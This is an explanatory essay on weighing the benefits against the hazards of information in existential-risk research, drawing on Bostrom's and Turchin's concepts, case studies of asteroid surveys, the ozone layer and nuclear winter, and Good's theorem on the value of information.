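# Info-benefits of existential-risk research: when information that helps prevent catastrophe outweighs its hazards

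## Existential risk, information hazards and information benefits

Existential risk research is the study of events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of ways to prevent them. Its usual subjects include nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence with badly chosen goals. The same finding may be useful to people with opposite aims. A report on the gaps in a country's disease surveillance helps the officials who can close them, but it could also help someone who wanted to avoid detection. Writers on the subject call this danger an information hazard, or info-hazard. In 2018 Alexey Turchin, who writes on catastrophic risks, proposed the term "info-benefit" for the help such information provides. He wrote that the info-benefits of discussing these risks openly have to exceed the info-hazards, or the research is useless.

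### Existential risk and maxipok

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002) defined an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either annihilate the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later writers usually start from this definition.

The word "permanently" rules out disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom therefore excluded a world war fought with conventional weapons, and even a Nazi-style empire that lasted a decade. A disaster that leaves people alive can still qualify if it blocks their further development forever.

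Bostrom measures existential risks by subjective probability, meaning the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know it could not have, but nobody had that assurance at the time, so Bostrom counts the test as an existential risk.

Bostrom also thought that people can't learn about existential risks by trial and error, as they do with most dangers, because an existential catastrophe leaves no second attempt. They need foresight, which takes research. In 2002, he complained that there was more scholarly work on the life of the dung fly than on existential risk. He asked for more studies, and for more public awareness so that people could debate countermeasures. But in the same paper he also worried about information spreading, and found it hard to see how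 anyone could contain what open biotechnology programmes generate, however grave the danger.

The definition of existential catastrophe is still disputed. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds the notion not completely clear and surveys alternative definitions. Among other questions, she asks whether to define such a catastrophe by the loss of potential or by the loss of expected value (roughly, how good the future would be on average, given the odds), and what kind of probability the definition should use. The choice of definition affects what anyone adding up the effects of a disclosure has to count.

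Bostrom drew from his definition a rule of thumb he called maxipok: maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential disaster. He thought the loss from such a disaster would be so large that reducing existential risk should dominate when people act for humankind as a whole. He did not offer maxipok as an absolute principle, since there are other moral aims. It differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Nobody can reduce existential risk to zero, so the worst case of every action includes extinction, and maximin therefore recommends whatever people would enjoy most if extinction were certain. Maxipok ranks actions only by how they change the probability of catastrophe. This makes it convenient for judging information, because the good and the harm that a disclosure does can be measured on the same scale.

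### Information hazards

Bostrom (2011) observes in *Information Hazards* that hardly anyone argues for ignorance as a general policy, yet societies cultivate it in special cases. Courts keep certain facts from juries, journals hide reviewers' names, and doctors running a drug trial do not tell patients who is getting the placebo. Bostrom wanted a vocabulary for the ways knowledge can do harm, and he defined an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm directly or enable somebody to cause it.

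He sorts these hazards partly by the form the information takes, and three of the forms come up constantly in arguments about existential risk.

A *data hazard* comes from specific details. Bostrom mentions a burglar who knows where a household keeps its money and when its members will be home. The burglary would be much harder without those details.

An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea, without a detailed specification. For example, if someone mentions that a second car can leave a car park on the first car's ticket by following closely enough, a driver who wants to avoid paying can use the idea without any measurements. Sometimes showing that something can be done is enough to create the hazard, because other people learn that it is worth trying.

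An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something that is already known. There are countless ways of doing harm, so singling out the promising ones saves a malicious person the work of searching for one. Trying to conceal information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a memoir by the former British intelligence officer Peter Wright. Bostrom thought it a rather dull book, but it became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

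Attention hazards are awkward for anyone who studies catastrophes. Bostrom points out that the better defenders focus on their worst vulnerabilities, the more useful their conclusions become to an adversary.

His full catalogue is much broader and even includes film spoilers. People have since used the term in ways he did not intend, and Convergence Analysis' 2020 explainer, *What are information hazards?*, corrects several of these uses. An information hazard is a risk, so it can exist even if no harm ever occurs. For example, a paper on a plausibly dangerous technology creates a hazard even if the technology later turns out to be safe. Most of the information hazards that matter for existential risk threaten people other than those who have the information, though some people use the term only for knowledge that harms whoever has it. Convergence Analysis prefers "potential information hazard"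 when nobody has a specific reason to suspect harm, and it advises against applying the label to all of biology.

In the discussion below that explainer, its writer adds that an information hazard is a risk of *some* harm, whether or not the benefits outweigh it. A finding can therefore be hazardous and still worth sharing, which would be impossible by definition if the term meant net harm.

Bostrom expressly declined to settle how common or serious these harms are, or how they compare with the many benefits of information, and he said that anyone who wanted to draw policy from his catalogue would have to address those questions first. He allowed that thinking about existential risk might do more harm than good, since a person who has a good idea will be tempted to share it. But he also stated a presumption, worded as something "one likes to believe", that investigations of existential risk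 and of most other risks tend on balance to reduce those risks. He added that ignorance is dangerous too, often more so than knowledge, and that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to carry on as though it did not exist.

In a footnote to his passage on dangerous biology, Bostrom comes close to the idea that Turchin later named. He notes that such research also brings better preventive medicines and treatments, and better knowledge of our vulnerabilities, but he does not develop the point. He closes by sketching two responses without choosing between them. One would steer research away from some areas of knowledge, and the other would uphold free inquiry and accept the resulting harm.

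### Turchin's info-benefit

Turchin started from the observation that Bostrom's typology covered only the hazards of information, though any piece of information might also help to prevent a catastrophe. He called this help an info-benefit, meaning the reduction in the probability of catastrophe that the information brings about. He used maxipok as his measure and took the value of a public statement to be its info-benefit minus its info-hazard.

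Turchin thought the benefits of public discussion were fairly obvious. Discussion raises awareness of a risk, helps people prepare and brings in money for prevention. More scientists can examine a risk that is discussed openly than one that a closed group keeps secret. Open discussion also lets researchers compare risks, which they cannot do if different groups each keep their own risk secret. He believed that uneven publicity had already distorted such comparisons, so that people overrated asteroids and underrated biological dangers.

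For the same reason, he rejected the blanket objection that a topic is off limits because it is an information hazard. Every significant result about existential risk changes what people know, and even good news about a new defence could help someone plan a way round it. He reasoned that because the objection applies to every such result, it cannot help anyone decide which ones to withhold.

Turchin himself proposed making strategic discussion public and leaving dangerous technical knowledge unpublished. Strategic discussion covers which risks exist, how they compare and what people might do about them. He reasoned that defenders, the people who can use information to lower a risk, need a complete list of dangers, because they cannot prevent one they have never thought of. A misuser, someone who would use the information to cause harm on purpose, needs technical knowledge of only one danger.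 A list of risks therefore helps defenders a great deal and, Turchin held, helps misusers little.

He considered technical information and ideas that make catastrophe look desirable to be among the most dangerous kinds of information. He regarded ideas about possible future risks as mainly useful, since they let people prepare or begin further research. He also held that the danger of information depends on what is already public, and that someone with a worrying new idea should first check whether it has appeared elsewhere, then ask a knowledgeable scientist in private. If the idea is published, he thought it should be in unsensational language, with some explanation of how to reduce the danger.

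An info-benefit is much narrower than the benefit of science in general. A treatment for eczema improves many lives but, as far as anyone can tell, does not affect whether humanity survives, so its info-benefit is about zero. A study of how to feed people after years of failed harvests might be useless in an ordinary decade and still have a large info-benefit. When Bostrom speaks of the many benefits of information, he means the whole range, including benefits like the eczema treatment. A publication can therefore bring large ordinary benefits while increasing existential risk on net. Because maxipok is a rule of thumb about one aim among several, it does not settle what to do about the ordinary benefits that restricting publication would sacrifice.

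It also matters that the information makes something safer. Existential risk is a matter of subjective probability, so good news alone can lower the estimate. If astronomers calculate that a worrying asteroid will miss the Earth, everyone's estimate of the danger falls, even though the asteroid was always going to miss. Turchin was referring to cases where better preparation makes survival more likely, which requires someone to act differently because of the information.

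Neither term covers harm from false information. Bostrom sets it aside at the start, with the example of people who wrongly come to believe that a carcinogenic drug is safe. A false alarm that diverts money from addressing a real danger may do as much damage as an accurate blueprint obtained by someone who would misuse it. But correcting a false alarm reduces the harm, while correcting errors in a blueprint would make it more dangerous. True and false warnings are harder to tell apart in advance, and researchers often have to decide whether to warn of a new danger before they know whether the warning is true.

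### Discovery, targeted disclosure and publication

Turchin's condition begins with open discussion and ends with research, but these are different acts. Suppose a locksmith discovers that a popular lock opens when knocked sharply. Until she tells someone, her discovery helps neither burglars nor the lock's owners. If she tells only the manufacturer, which can change the design, that is targeted disclosure, meaning she gives the information only to those best placed to reduce the risk. If she posts a video, she has published the discovery, and owners who see it can buy a different lock, but burglars who see it also learn which doors to try.

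With existential risks, discovery, targeted disclosure and publication each have their own info-benefit and info-hazard. An undisclosed discovery can already be a hazard, because Bostrom's definition includes *potential* dissemination. In his account of military research, results get out when spies obtain the plans or the enemy watches the new tactics and copies them. Discovery seldom protects anyone unless the discoverer can act on it. Targeted disclosure gives the information to people who can use it for protection, but the discoverer has to trust them and guess correctly who they should be. Publication reaches defenders the discoverer would never have thought to contact, but it also reaches misusers and cannot be undone.

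The decisions also fall to different people at different times. A researcher or funder decides whether to look for something long before an editor decides whether to publish it. A result may have been worth seeking even if there is a strong case against publishing it, and a good reason to tell a health ministry may not be a reason to tell the public. Turchin's proposal to keep technical detail closed is a rule about publication, so it leaves open whether researchers should look for such detail and whom they may tell once they have it.

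## How knowledge of a danger can prevent a catastrophe

Telling a health ministry or the whole world about a danger helps prevent a catastrophe only if the finding is correct, people believe it, and it reaches someone who can act. That person must then act, and the action must work in time.

The info-benefit is roughly the probability of the catastrophe if nobody had the information, multiplied by the probability that all six conditions hold. Even if each condition has an 80% chance of holding once the earlier ones do, all six hold only about 26% of the time, so the information would lower a 1% risk to about 0.74%. If each condition had a 90% chance, the benefit would double. This calculation is simplified, because most real measures reduce a danger without removing it. The starting probability also has to account for what people would have done without the information, or the calculation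 will overstate the benefit.

Geologists warned officials of the danger to the Colombian town of Armero in 1985, but nobody evacuated it. The volcano Nevado del Ruiz had become restless in late 1984, and in October 1985 geologists presented an accurate hazard map that put Armero in the path of its mudflows. Officials had the map weeks before the eruption, but some thought it alarmist. On the night of 13 November, an eruption melted part of the ice on the summit. The mud took more than two hours to reach the town, and high ground was within walking distance, but about 23,000 people died in the disaster. The volcanologist Barry Voight, who reconstructed the events in 1990, blamed misjudgement, indecision and bureaucratic short-sightedness rather than the science.

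In response to the disaster at Armero, the United States set up a team to help foreign governments with volcanoes that might erupt. In 1991 the team worked with Philippine scientists at Mount Pinatubo, and this time the authorities moved tens of thousands of people away before the main eruption. The US Geological Survey later estimated that the forecasts had saved at least 5,000 lives.

### Ways that information lowers risk

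How people can act on knowledge of a danger depends on the danger. Sometimes the information shows whether a danger is real, and it can lower the risk only if some possible result would change what people do. The physicists who calculated whether an atomic explosion could ignite the atmosphere could have called off the test if the answer had been yes.

Measurements also help people choose between dangers, since money spent on a minor one is not available for a major one. In *Value of GCR Information*, Barrett (2017) calculates the value of reducing uncertainty about such dangers before choosing between measures against two global catastrophic risks (GCRs), asteroid impacts and nuclear war.

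Knowing how a disaster would kill people makes it easier to build countermeasures. If most of the deaths after a large asteroid impact would come from failed harvests, food stocks are a defence. They would also help after a giant volcanic eruption or a nuclear war, so a government can justify them without knowing which of these is most likely.

Accidents by well-meaning people are probably the easiest to prevent with information, because these people don't want to cause harm and only need to learn that their work is dangerous. Scientists hoped to prevent such an accident in 2024 when they warned against making mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. Some of the scientists who signed the warning had once hoped to create these bacteria.

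It is harder to change the intentions of people who control weapons. They already know that the weapons kill, and they have reasons for keeping them. Information might still deter them if it convinces them that using the weapons would also destroy their own side.

Lastly, information can make an agreement possible. Governments hesitate to give something up if their rivals might cheat. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. They left out underground tests, largely because they could not agree on how to check for them. Verification became less of an obstacle as seismologists got better at telling explosions from earthquakes.

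### Asteroid surveys

Asteroids are a good example of what measurement alone can do, because they make no decisions that people need to influence. In 1998 a NASA official told the US Congress that within ten years the agency would find 90% of the near-Earth objects larger than 1 kilometre, a search that became known as the Spaceguard Survey. Near-Earth objects are asteroids and comets whose orbits bring them close to the Earth's, and an impact by one that large could disrupt the climate worldwide and kill billions of people.

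Morrison (2008), in *NEO News (07/01/08) Population and impact frequency*, reproduces the planetary scientist Alan Harris's assessment of the survey. By June 2008 astronomers had found 742 of these large asteroids, and Harris estimated that there were 940 in all, which made the catalogue 79% complete. He could estimate the total from the survey itself, because if nearly all the asteroids a telescope picks up on a given night are already in the catalogue, few can be left to find. The real calculation is more complicated, because some orbits are harder to observe than others. The count has since risen to 874, with about 50 still to find, according to NASA's *Near-Earth Asteroids as of August 2025* (2025), which makes the catalogue about 95% complete.

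The estimated risk fell as astronomers found more of the asteroids. *Defending Planet Earth* (US National Research Council, 2010) put the expected death toll from impacts at more than 1,000 a year before the survey and 91 a year once it was about 85% complete. These figures are averages over very long periods in which almost every year has no deaths and a very few have an enormous number.

Part of that drop came from Harris's conclusion that there were fewer mid-sized asteroids than people had assumed, which put the risk from them at about a third of an official 2003 estimate. He noted that this part of the risk had disappeared without anyone looking at the sky. But he credited the survey with cutting the estimated risk from large asteroids more than tenfold.

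Finding that an asteroid will not hit Earth changes only the estimate of the risk, as Harris pointed out in a status report on SpaceRef. The National Research Council committee compared an asteroid survey to looking both ways before crossing the street, which doesn't affect the traffic but is essential for deciding when to cross.

In hindsight, it is hard to find much info-benefit in the survey, though it brought good news. None of the large asteroids in the catalogue threatens the Earth in the next century, so people would have been just as safe from them without it.

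The benefit is visible from the position of someone deciding in the 1990s whether to pay for the search. The committee put the average gap between impacts by 1-kilometre objects at about 700,000 years, so the chance of one in the next century was about 1 in 7,000. Suppose that the search would find nine in ten of these objects early enough, and that people could then deflect half of those on a collision course (the half is an invented figure). The search would then have lowered the chance of such an impact by about 1 in 16,000. The reassuring result doesn't mean the money was wasted, because nobody knew beforehand what the search would find.

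Much less of this benefit concerns human extinction. The committee classifies a 1-kilometre asteroid impact as only a possible global catastrophe. Objects about 10 kilometres across, the size that probably killed the dinosaurs, hit Earth roughly once in 100 million years, or one chance in a million per century. Harris thought astronomers had already found every near-Earth asteroid of that size, three in total. He compared the remaining risk to that of dying in a fireworks accident and asked how far it was worth reducing, since each further reduction costs more than the last. The survey is also useful for showing that a danger is small, because the money can then be spent elsewhere.

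#### The alarm over 2024 YR4

In early 2025, the asteroid 2024 YR4 tested the warning system. It was probably 40 to 90 metres across, large enough to devastate a city but too small to threaten humanity as a whole. Warnings about a larger asteroid would go through the same channels.

On 27 January, the estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032 was 1.2%. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) is a worldwide group of observatories and modellers that the United Nations recommended setting up. It warns governments, through the UN's Office for Outer Space Affairs, when an object larger than about 10 metres has more than a 1% chance of impact. IAWN issued its first such warning for 2024 YR4, according to *Asteroid 2024 YR4 will not impact the Moon*, a notice from the European Space Agency.

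The estimate then climbed to 3.1% on 18 February, the highest NASA had ever recorded for an object of that size or larger. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) records that it fell to 1.5% the next day and to 0.28% after another night of observations. By 23 February it was 0.004%, or 1 in 26,000, and IAWN issued its *Final Notification* (2025) the following day.

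The probability of an Earth impact rose and then fell because new observations narrowed the range of positions where the asteroid might be on the critical date. Early observations left a long strip of possible positions, which later ones shortened. While the Earth was still inside the strip, it took up a growing share of it, so the probability rose. Once the Earth was outside the strip, the probability fell sharply. The same thing then happened with the Moon. The chance of a lunar impact was 1.7% when the Earth was out of danger and later reached 4.3%. NASA (2026) ruled out a lunar impact after the James Webb Space Telescope observed the asteroid again in February 2026, and explained that the asteroid's orbit had not shifted but was now known more precisely.

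An event given a 3% chance should fail to happen about 97 times in 100. People who do not understand this could easily have concluded, wrongly, from the headlines on 18 February and a week later that the astronomers had made a mistake, and they may take the next warning less seriously.

The episode rehearsed only the warning stage of preventing an impact. Three calculation centres, two of them outside NASA, agreed on the figures, and the warning reached its intended recipients, but nobody had to launch anything. NASA's planetary defence officer, Kelly Fast, said the agency had located only about 40% of the roughly 25,000 near-Earth asteroids larger than 140 metres (Washington Times, 2026). NASA showed in 2022 that it could nudge a small asteroid off its path by crashing a spacecraft into it, but according to the same report, nobody currently has a way to deflect a threatening one.

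The National Research Council committee noted that a deflection takes years or decades to carry out, so people who wait until they know the orbit well enough to be sure of an impact may be too late. The committee thought governments needed plans that come into force at some probability of impact well below 100%.

#### Sagan and Ostro's objection

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro warned in *Nature* in 1994 that a technique for pushing a dangerous asteroid away from the Earth could also push a harmless one towards it. Far more asteroids pass fairly close to the Earth than would hit it, so there would be many more opportunities to misuse the technique than emergencies that required it. Sagan and Ostro did not object to searching for asteroids, but given how some twentieth-century leaders had behaved, they feared that building a deflection system too early could create a greater danger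 than the asteroids themselves.

On the invented figures above, search and deflection together lower the chance of a catastrophic impact by about 1 in 16,000 per century. A standing deflection system would do more harm than good if the chance of someone using it to cause a comparable impact exceeded that. The chance of misuse may well be far lower, because it would take a space programme, great precision and years of work that no astronomer noticed, and a state with those resources probably has nuclear missiles, which are much quicker. But 1 in 16,000 leaves little margin for error. The obvious compromise is to keep searching and build a deflector only when a survey finds something to deflect, though this works badly if the survey gives a few years of warning rather than decades.

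### The ozone layer

Knowledge of the danger to the ozone layer led to a treaty, though it took thirteen years. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a paper on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators. CFCs are so stable that almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down. Molina and Rowland reasoned that the gases would drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split them and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone in a cycle that releases the chlorine again, so one atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. Because ozone absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light, losing it would mean more skin cancer, cataracts and crop damage.

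People were slow to believe this. CFC manufacturers disputed the theory. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses kept growing. Changing scientific estimates also made it harder to persuade people. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences expected CFCs eventually to destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to between 2% and 4%.

In May 1985 Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third since the early 1970s. None of the computer models had predicted this, because the modellers had left out chemical reactions on the surfaces of icy clouds. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments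 tightened it in 1990 and 1992 into an agreement to phase the gases out altogether.

In 2009, Paul Newman and colleagues at NASA simulated a world without the treaty, assuming that production of ozone-depleting gases would have kept growing by 3% a year. In their simulation, the world had lost 17% of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67% by 2065. By 2060, the ultraviolet light that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes in summer. Martyn Chipperfield and colleagues estimated in 2015 that without the treaty, the Antarctic ozone hole would already have been about 40% larger by 2013.

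Ozone depletion was a global danger, but not clearly an existential one. Losing two thirds of the ozone layer would have been terrible for human health, and perhaps for farming and ocean life. It is much less certain that the loss could have ended civilisation, and extinction seems unlikely, since people can shelter from ultraviolet light and the damage would have taken decades to build up. The Montreal Protocol might therefore score quite low under maxipok.

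These simulations also don't measure the value of the 1974 warning. Newman's team compared the treaty with a world in which nobody reacts for ninety years, even as two thirds of the ozone disappears. That is a good way to measure what CFCs can do, but people would have reacted sooner even if Molina and Rowland had worked on something else. The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its station since the 1950s and would still have noticed the hole. Other chemists were already studying how chlorine destroys ozone, and James Lovelock had already detected CFCs in the air, so somebody would almost certainly have worked out that CFCs were destroying ozone.

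So the warning probably brought action forward by some years. The common CFCs stay in the atmosphere for roughly fifty to a hundred years, so each year of delay would have added to a stock that nobody can remove. If the hole had appeared before anyone suspected CFCs, researchers would have had to find the cause while it grew. By 1985, CFCs were already the leading suspected cause, manufacturers had begun looking into substitutes, and diplomats had just agreed on a framework for negotiations. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the Antarctic hole played little part in the talks because nobody had yet established its cause. If he was right, the 1974 theory deserves more of the credit than the discovery of the hole.

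The ozone case was also unusually favourable. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and they could sell the replacements. Nobody wanted to destroy the ozone layer, so publishing how CFCs damage it did not help anyone do harm. Expecting the same results where those conditions are missing would be risky.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the idea that smoke from burning cities could cool the whole planet. Sunlight would heat the soot and lift it into the stratosphere, where there is no rain to wash it out. The soot would then block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982. In December 1983, Richard Turco, Carl Sagan and three colleagues published the paper that made the subject famous. They calculated that a war with several thousand megatons of explosions could lower temperatures on land to between −15 and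 −25 °C.

If the theory of nuclear winter was right, a country that struck first would see its own people starve even if the enemy never fired back. That mattered to anyone who thought a country could win a nuclear war by striking first. The harm to the attacker was the new information, since people had known about blast and radiation for decades.

There is some testimony that warnings about nuclear winter had an effect. In a 1985 interview, Ronald Reagan said reputable scientists were warning that a nuclear war might have no winner because it could wipe out the Earth as people knew it. He also mentioned the cold summer after a nineteenth-century volcanic eruption. In 2000, Mikhail Gorbachev said that American and Soviet models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act. In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) says there is strong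 evidence that the warnings influenced both leaders' thinking at their meetings in 1985 and 1986.

It seems too generous to call Gorbachev's account strong evidence, since he was speaking more than a decade later and political leaders have reasons to remember their motives kindly. There were also other reasons to disarm. Reagan disliked nuclear weapons before anyone had heard of nuclear winter, the Soviet Union was struggling to pay for the arms race, and the Chernobyl accident of 1986 frightened people on both sides. The two leaders might have signed the same treaty in 1987 even if Turco and Sagan had never published. Nuclear winter research plausibly made some difference, but it's very hard to say how much.

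#### Whether the finding was correct

Another weakness of the 1983 paper was its one-dimensional model, which treated the atmosphere as a single column of air and so left out the oceans' warming effect on the continents. In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider published results from a three-dimensional model that showed much milder cooling, closer to an autumn than a winter. They considered the most apocalyptic conclusions very improbable, but they still expected a war to damage agriculture badly.

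Interest revived in 2007, when a group that included Turco argued that even a war between India and Pakistan could cool the climate. According to Ingram, researchers at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory concluded in 2018 that such a war would probably not have global winter effects, and the two camps exchanged replies. Then a study of the 2017 Canadian wildfires found that their smoke had risen as high as 23 kilometres and stayed in the stratosphere for more than eight months. Ingram regards this as strong support for the nuclear winter hypothesis. It supports the claim that sunlight can lift soot that high, but much of the disagreement is about how much soot a burning city would send up, which the wildfire study does not settle.

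One of the gloomier estimates comes from a 2022 study, which Ingram used in his survey. It estimated that five billion people could starve within about three years of a full-scale war between the United States and Russia.

If the 1983 figures were too high but persuaded leaders to disarm anyway, the risk would have gone down even though the finding was partly wrong. It is better to treat that outcome as luck than as an exception to the rule that every link must hold. The same willingness to believe an exaggerated claim could have sent leaders in a harmful direction, and when critics expose an exaggeration, people have less reason to trust the next warning. Enough of the original claim may still hold to make the question academic, since even a few degrees of cooling could cause famine.

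#### Survey experiments

Ingram, a researcher at the University of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, tested whether learning about nuclear winter changes how people think a nuclear attack should be answered. In January 2023 he surveyed 3,000 people online, half in Britain and half in the United States. Half of each national group first answered questions about nuclear winter and then saw two infographics on it for about a minute. All participants then read two invented news stories, in which Ukraine fired missiles deep into Russia and Russia responded by exploding three nuclear weapons over mostly rural parts of Ukraine. They then rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

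Most people did not want a nuclear strike, whether or not they had seen the infographics. Among Americans, 158 of the 750 who had not seen them supported a strike, compared with 131 of the 750 who had. In Britain, the numbers were 157 and 135. Support was about three percentage points lower among the people who knew more.

Ingram describes all his findings as statistically significant at the 95% level. On a simple comparison of proportions, the overall difference passes that test for the two countries combined, but not for either country alone. He also reports that support for retaliation fell more among supporters of the governing parties, from 24.6% to 15.8% among Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% among British Conservatives. The Conservative figures rest on a few dozen supporters of retaliation. The Democratic figures are more puzzling, because they account for the entire American effect.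 Among other Americans, 62 uninformed participants and 65 informed ones supported a strike. Either the information works only on some people or part of this is chance, and one survey isn't enough to tell which.

It is also unclear what people learned from the infographics, which showed deaths from the explosions as well as from famine. The informed group had just estimated how many people a war would kill, so some of the effect may have come simply from thinking about mass death. ScienceAlert noted that the report had not been peer-reviewed.

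Other experiments had similar results with a different kind of information. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support*, a digest by the anti-war group World BEYOND War, describes American surveys from 2018. People became less likely to support a nuclear attack after reading vivid descriptions of what it does to a city, and so did people who read about the risk of retaliation. So there is reasonable evidence that information about consequences can shift opinion slightly, at least for the duration of a survey.

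These survey results are a long way from making anything safer, because the respondents do not control weapons. Their views may matter indirectly, since in other experiments officials became more willing to endorse nuclear first use against a country without nuclear weapons when they learned that the public supported it. But a president with minutes to decide is in a very different position from someone answering a survey at home.

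Awareness of nuclear winter could arguably make nuclear war either more or less likely. Ingram surveyed people about retaliation, the threat of which is supposed to deter attacks. If a government believed that its rival's public would never accept a nuclear response, it might be more tempted to strike. But a government that takes nuclear winter seriously has a reason not to strike even if it expects no response. Ingram worries that deterrence is less stable when decision-makers do not understand the largest consequences of a war. Whether knowledge of nuclear winter is an info-benefit depends mainly on which of these effects is bigger, and his survey could not test that.

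### Crediting a warning with a catastrophe that did not happen

The value of a warning is often easy to see when people ignore it, as the deaths at Armero showed. If they heed it, the warning may look like a false alarm because there are no deaths to count.

For smaller disasters, comparison can show whether a warning prevented the harm or was mistaken. In 1976, after an influenza outbreak at an army base, American officials feared a deadly pandemic, and the government vaccinated more than 40 million people. No pandemic came, but other countries had none either, though they had not run such a campaign. The warning had been wrong. Nobody can make that comparison for a danger to all humanity, because there is no unwarned world to compare with ours.

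Humanity's long survival is also weak evidence that warnings work. If a warning about an extinction-level danger had ever failed, nobody would be left to write about it. People today would see the same record of survival whether earlier warnings had worked or the dangers had been minor.

Even when people clearly prevented something, it may be unclear how to divide the credit. The Montreal Protocol needed the chemists who found the mechanism, the diplomats who negotiated, and the engineers who developed substitutes. Each group could truthfully say that the treaty would have failed without it, but if each claims all the avoided damage, the total is three times the real amount. Someone deciding whether to fund more research needs to consider what it would add to everything else that is likely to happen. The ozone warning may have added ten years' head start on a solution, while a survey of large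 asteroids adds a small reduction in an already small risk.

Models can fill some of the gap, as they did for ozone, but they depend on assumptions about how people would have behaved. Simulating chlorine chemistry was much easier for Newman's team than simulating the politics of a world that discovered the ozone hole with no theory to explain it would have been. For nuclear winter, the main uncertainty is what Reagan and Gorbachev would have decided in 1986, which no model can determine.

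Testing the links one at a time, before anything goes wrong, is often more practical. Astronomers can measure how quickly an alert reaches governments, engineers can find out whether a spacecraft moves an asteroid, and officials can run exercises to see whether they would believe a warning and act on it. A good result on one link does not prove that the whole chain would hold, but a bad result limits the possible benefit. If exercises suggest that officials would ignore a certain kind of warning nine times out of ten, even a perfect warning of that kind could remove no more than a tenth of the danger.

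## What information is worth to one decision-maker, and how an adversary changes that

The value of information is how much better a decision-maker can expect a choice to turn out if she gets the information first. Suppose a government faces two dangers. One has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and the other a 0.2% chance, but nobody knows which is which, and the government can afford to halve only one of the risks. If it picks at random, it is equally likely to remove 1 percentage point of risk or 0.1, so it removes 0.55 on average. If it first learns which danger is larger, it removes 1 point for certain. The information is worth the difference, 0.45 percentage points.

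Decision theorists call this figure the expected value of perfect information, because the government has no remaining doubt about anything that matters to its choice. No real study could be worth more. With a study that identifies the larger danger 80% of the time, the government would remove 0.82 points on average, so the study is worth 0.27 points. A study that is right half the time is worth nothing, because it is no more accurate than a coin toss.

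Information is also worth nothing if it cannot change the choice. Suppose engineers know how to halve the first danger but have no idea what to do about the second. The government will spend its money on the first whatever a study finds, and will remove 0.55 points on average. The study is equally worthless to a government that can afford to halve both dangers, because it would do so and remove 1.1 points whichever was larger. The same finding was worth 0.45 points to a government that could afford to halve either danger but not both.

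### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers the expected utility of a lone rational agent. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer, who had asked why anyone should collect more evidence after working out the probabilities from the evidence they already have.

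Others had found the answer before him. The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched a proof in the 1920s, in a manuscript published in 1990 as *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, points to a neglected version in a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

The proof depends on the order of two operations, as Skyrms shows in *The Value of Knowledge*. For each option and each possible result of a study, write down how good the option would be given that result, multiplied by the probability of the result. Someone who chooses now must settle on one option, so she adds up each option's entries and takes the highest total. Someone who waits can take the highest entry for each result and add those up. In symbols, with *g* for an entry, *j* for the options and *k* for the results:

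Σₖ maxⱼ *g*(*k*, *j*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *g*(*k*, *j*)

The left side can't be smaller, because someone who waits can still pick the same option every time. For the government with two dangers, each option has entries of 0.5 and 0.05, which total 0.55, while the best entries for the two results total 1. The two sides are equal if every result would lead to the same choice, or if the decision-maker already knew what the result would be.

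The theorem is about expected value, so information can still lead to a worse outcome in a particular case. The 80% reliable study is wrong one time in five, and the government then acts against the wrong danger, sometimes when a blind guess would have been right.

Skyrms also spells out two things Good assumed, that the information is free and that getting it does not disturb the thing it is about. Skyrms illustrates the second with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, says he is sure it is dry because he lit it to check. A calculation of whether an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere satisfies this second condition, but a trial explosion would not.

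The decision-maker must also be certain that she will revise her probabilities correctly and then choose the best option. Skyrms imagines a compulsive loser who draws the right conclusion from an experiment and then picks the worst act available. A more realistic example is officials who treat an accurate hazard map as alarmist. The guarantee in Good's theorem does not apply to them, even though they could have ignored the map without being any worse off.

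The theorem still holds if an observation makes something more probable without making it certain. It fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an act by how good things are likely to be given that one performs it, even if the act doesn't cause them. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you also to take a visible $1,000. Suppose she lets you look inside first and predicts just as well for people who look. You would then take the box and the $1,000 whatever you saw, so she has probably left the box empty. An evidential decision theorist would therefore refuse a free look. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls Good's conclusion "clearly false", but it disputes the theorem's presuppositions, and the inequality itself is sound.

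Newcomb's problem is unusual, but as in ordinary conflict, somebody else has acted on a guess about what you would do with the information.

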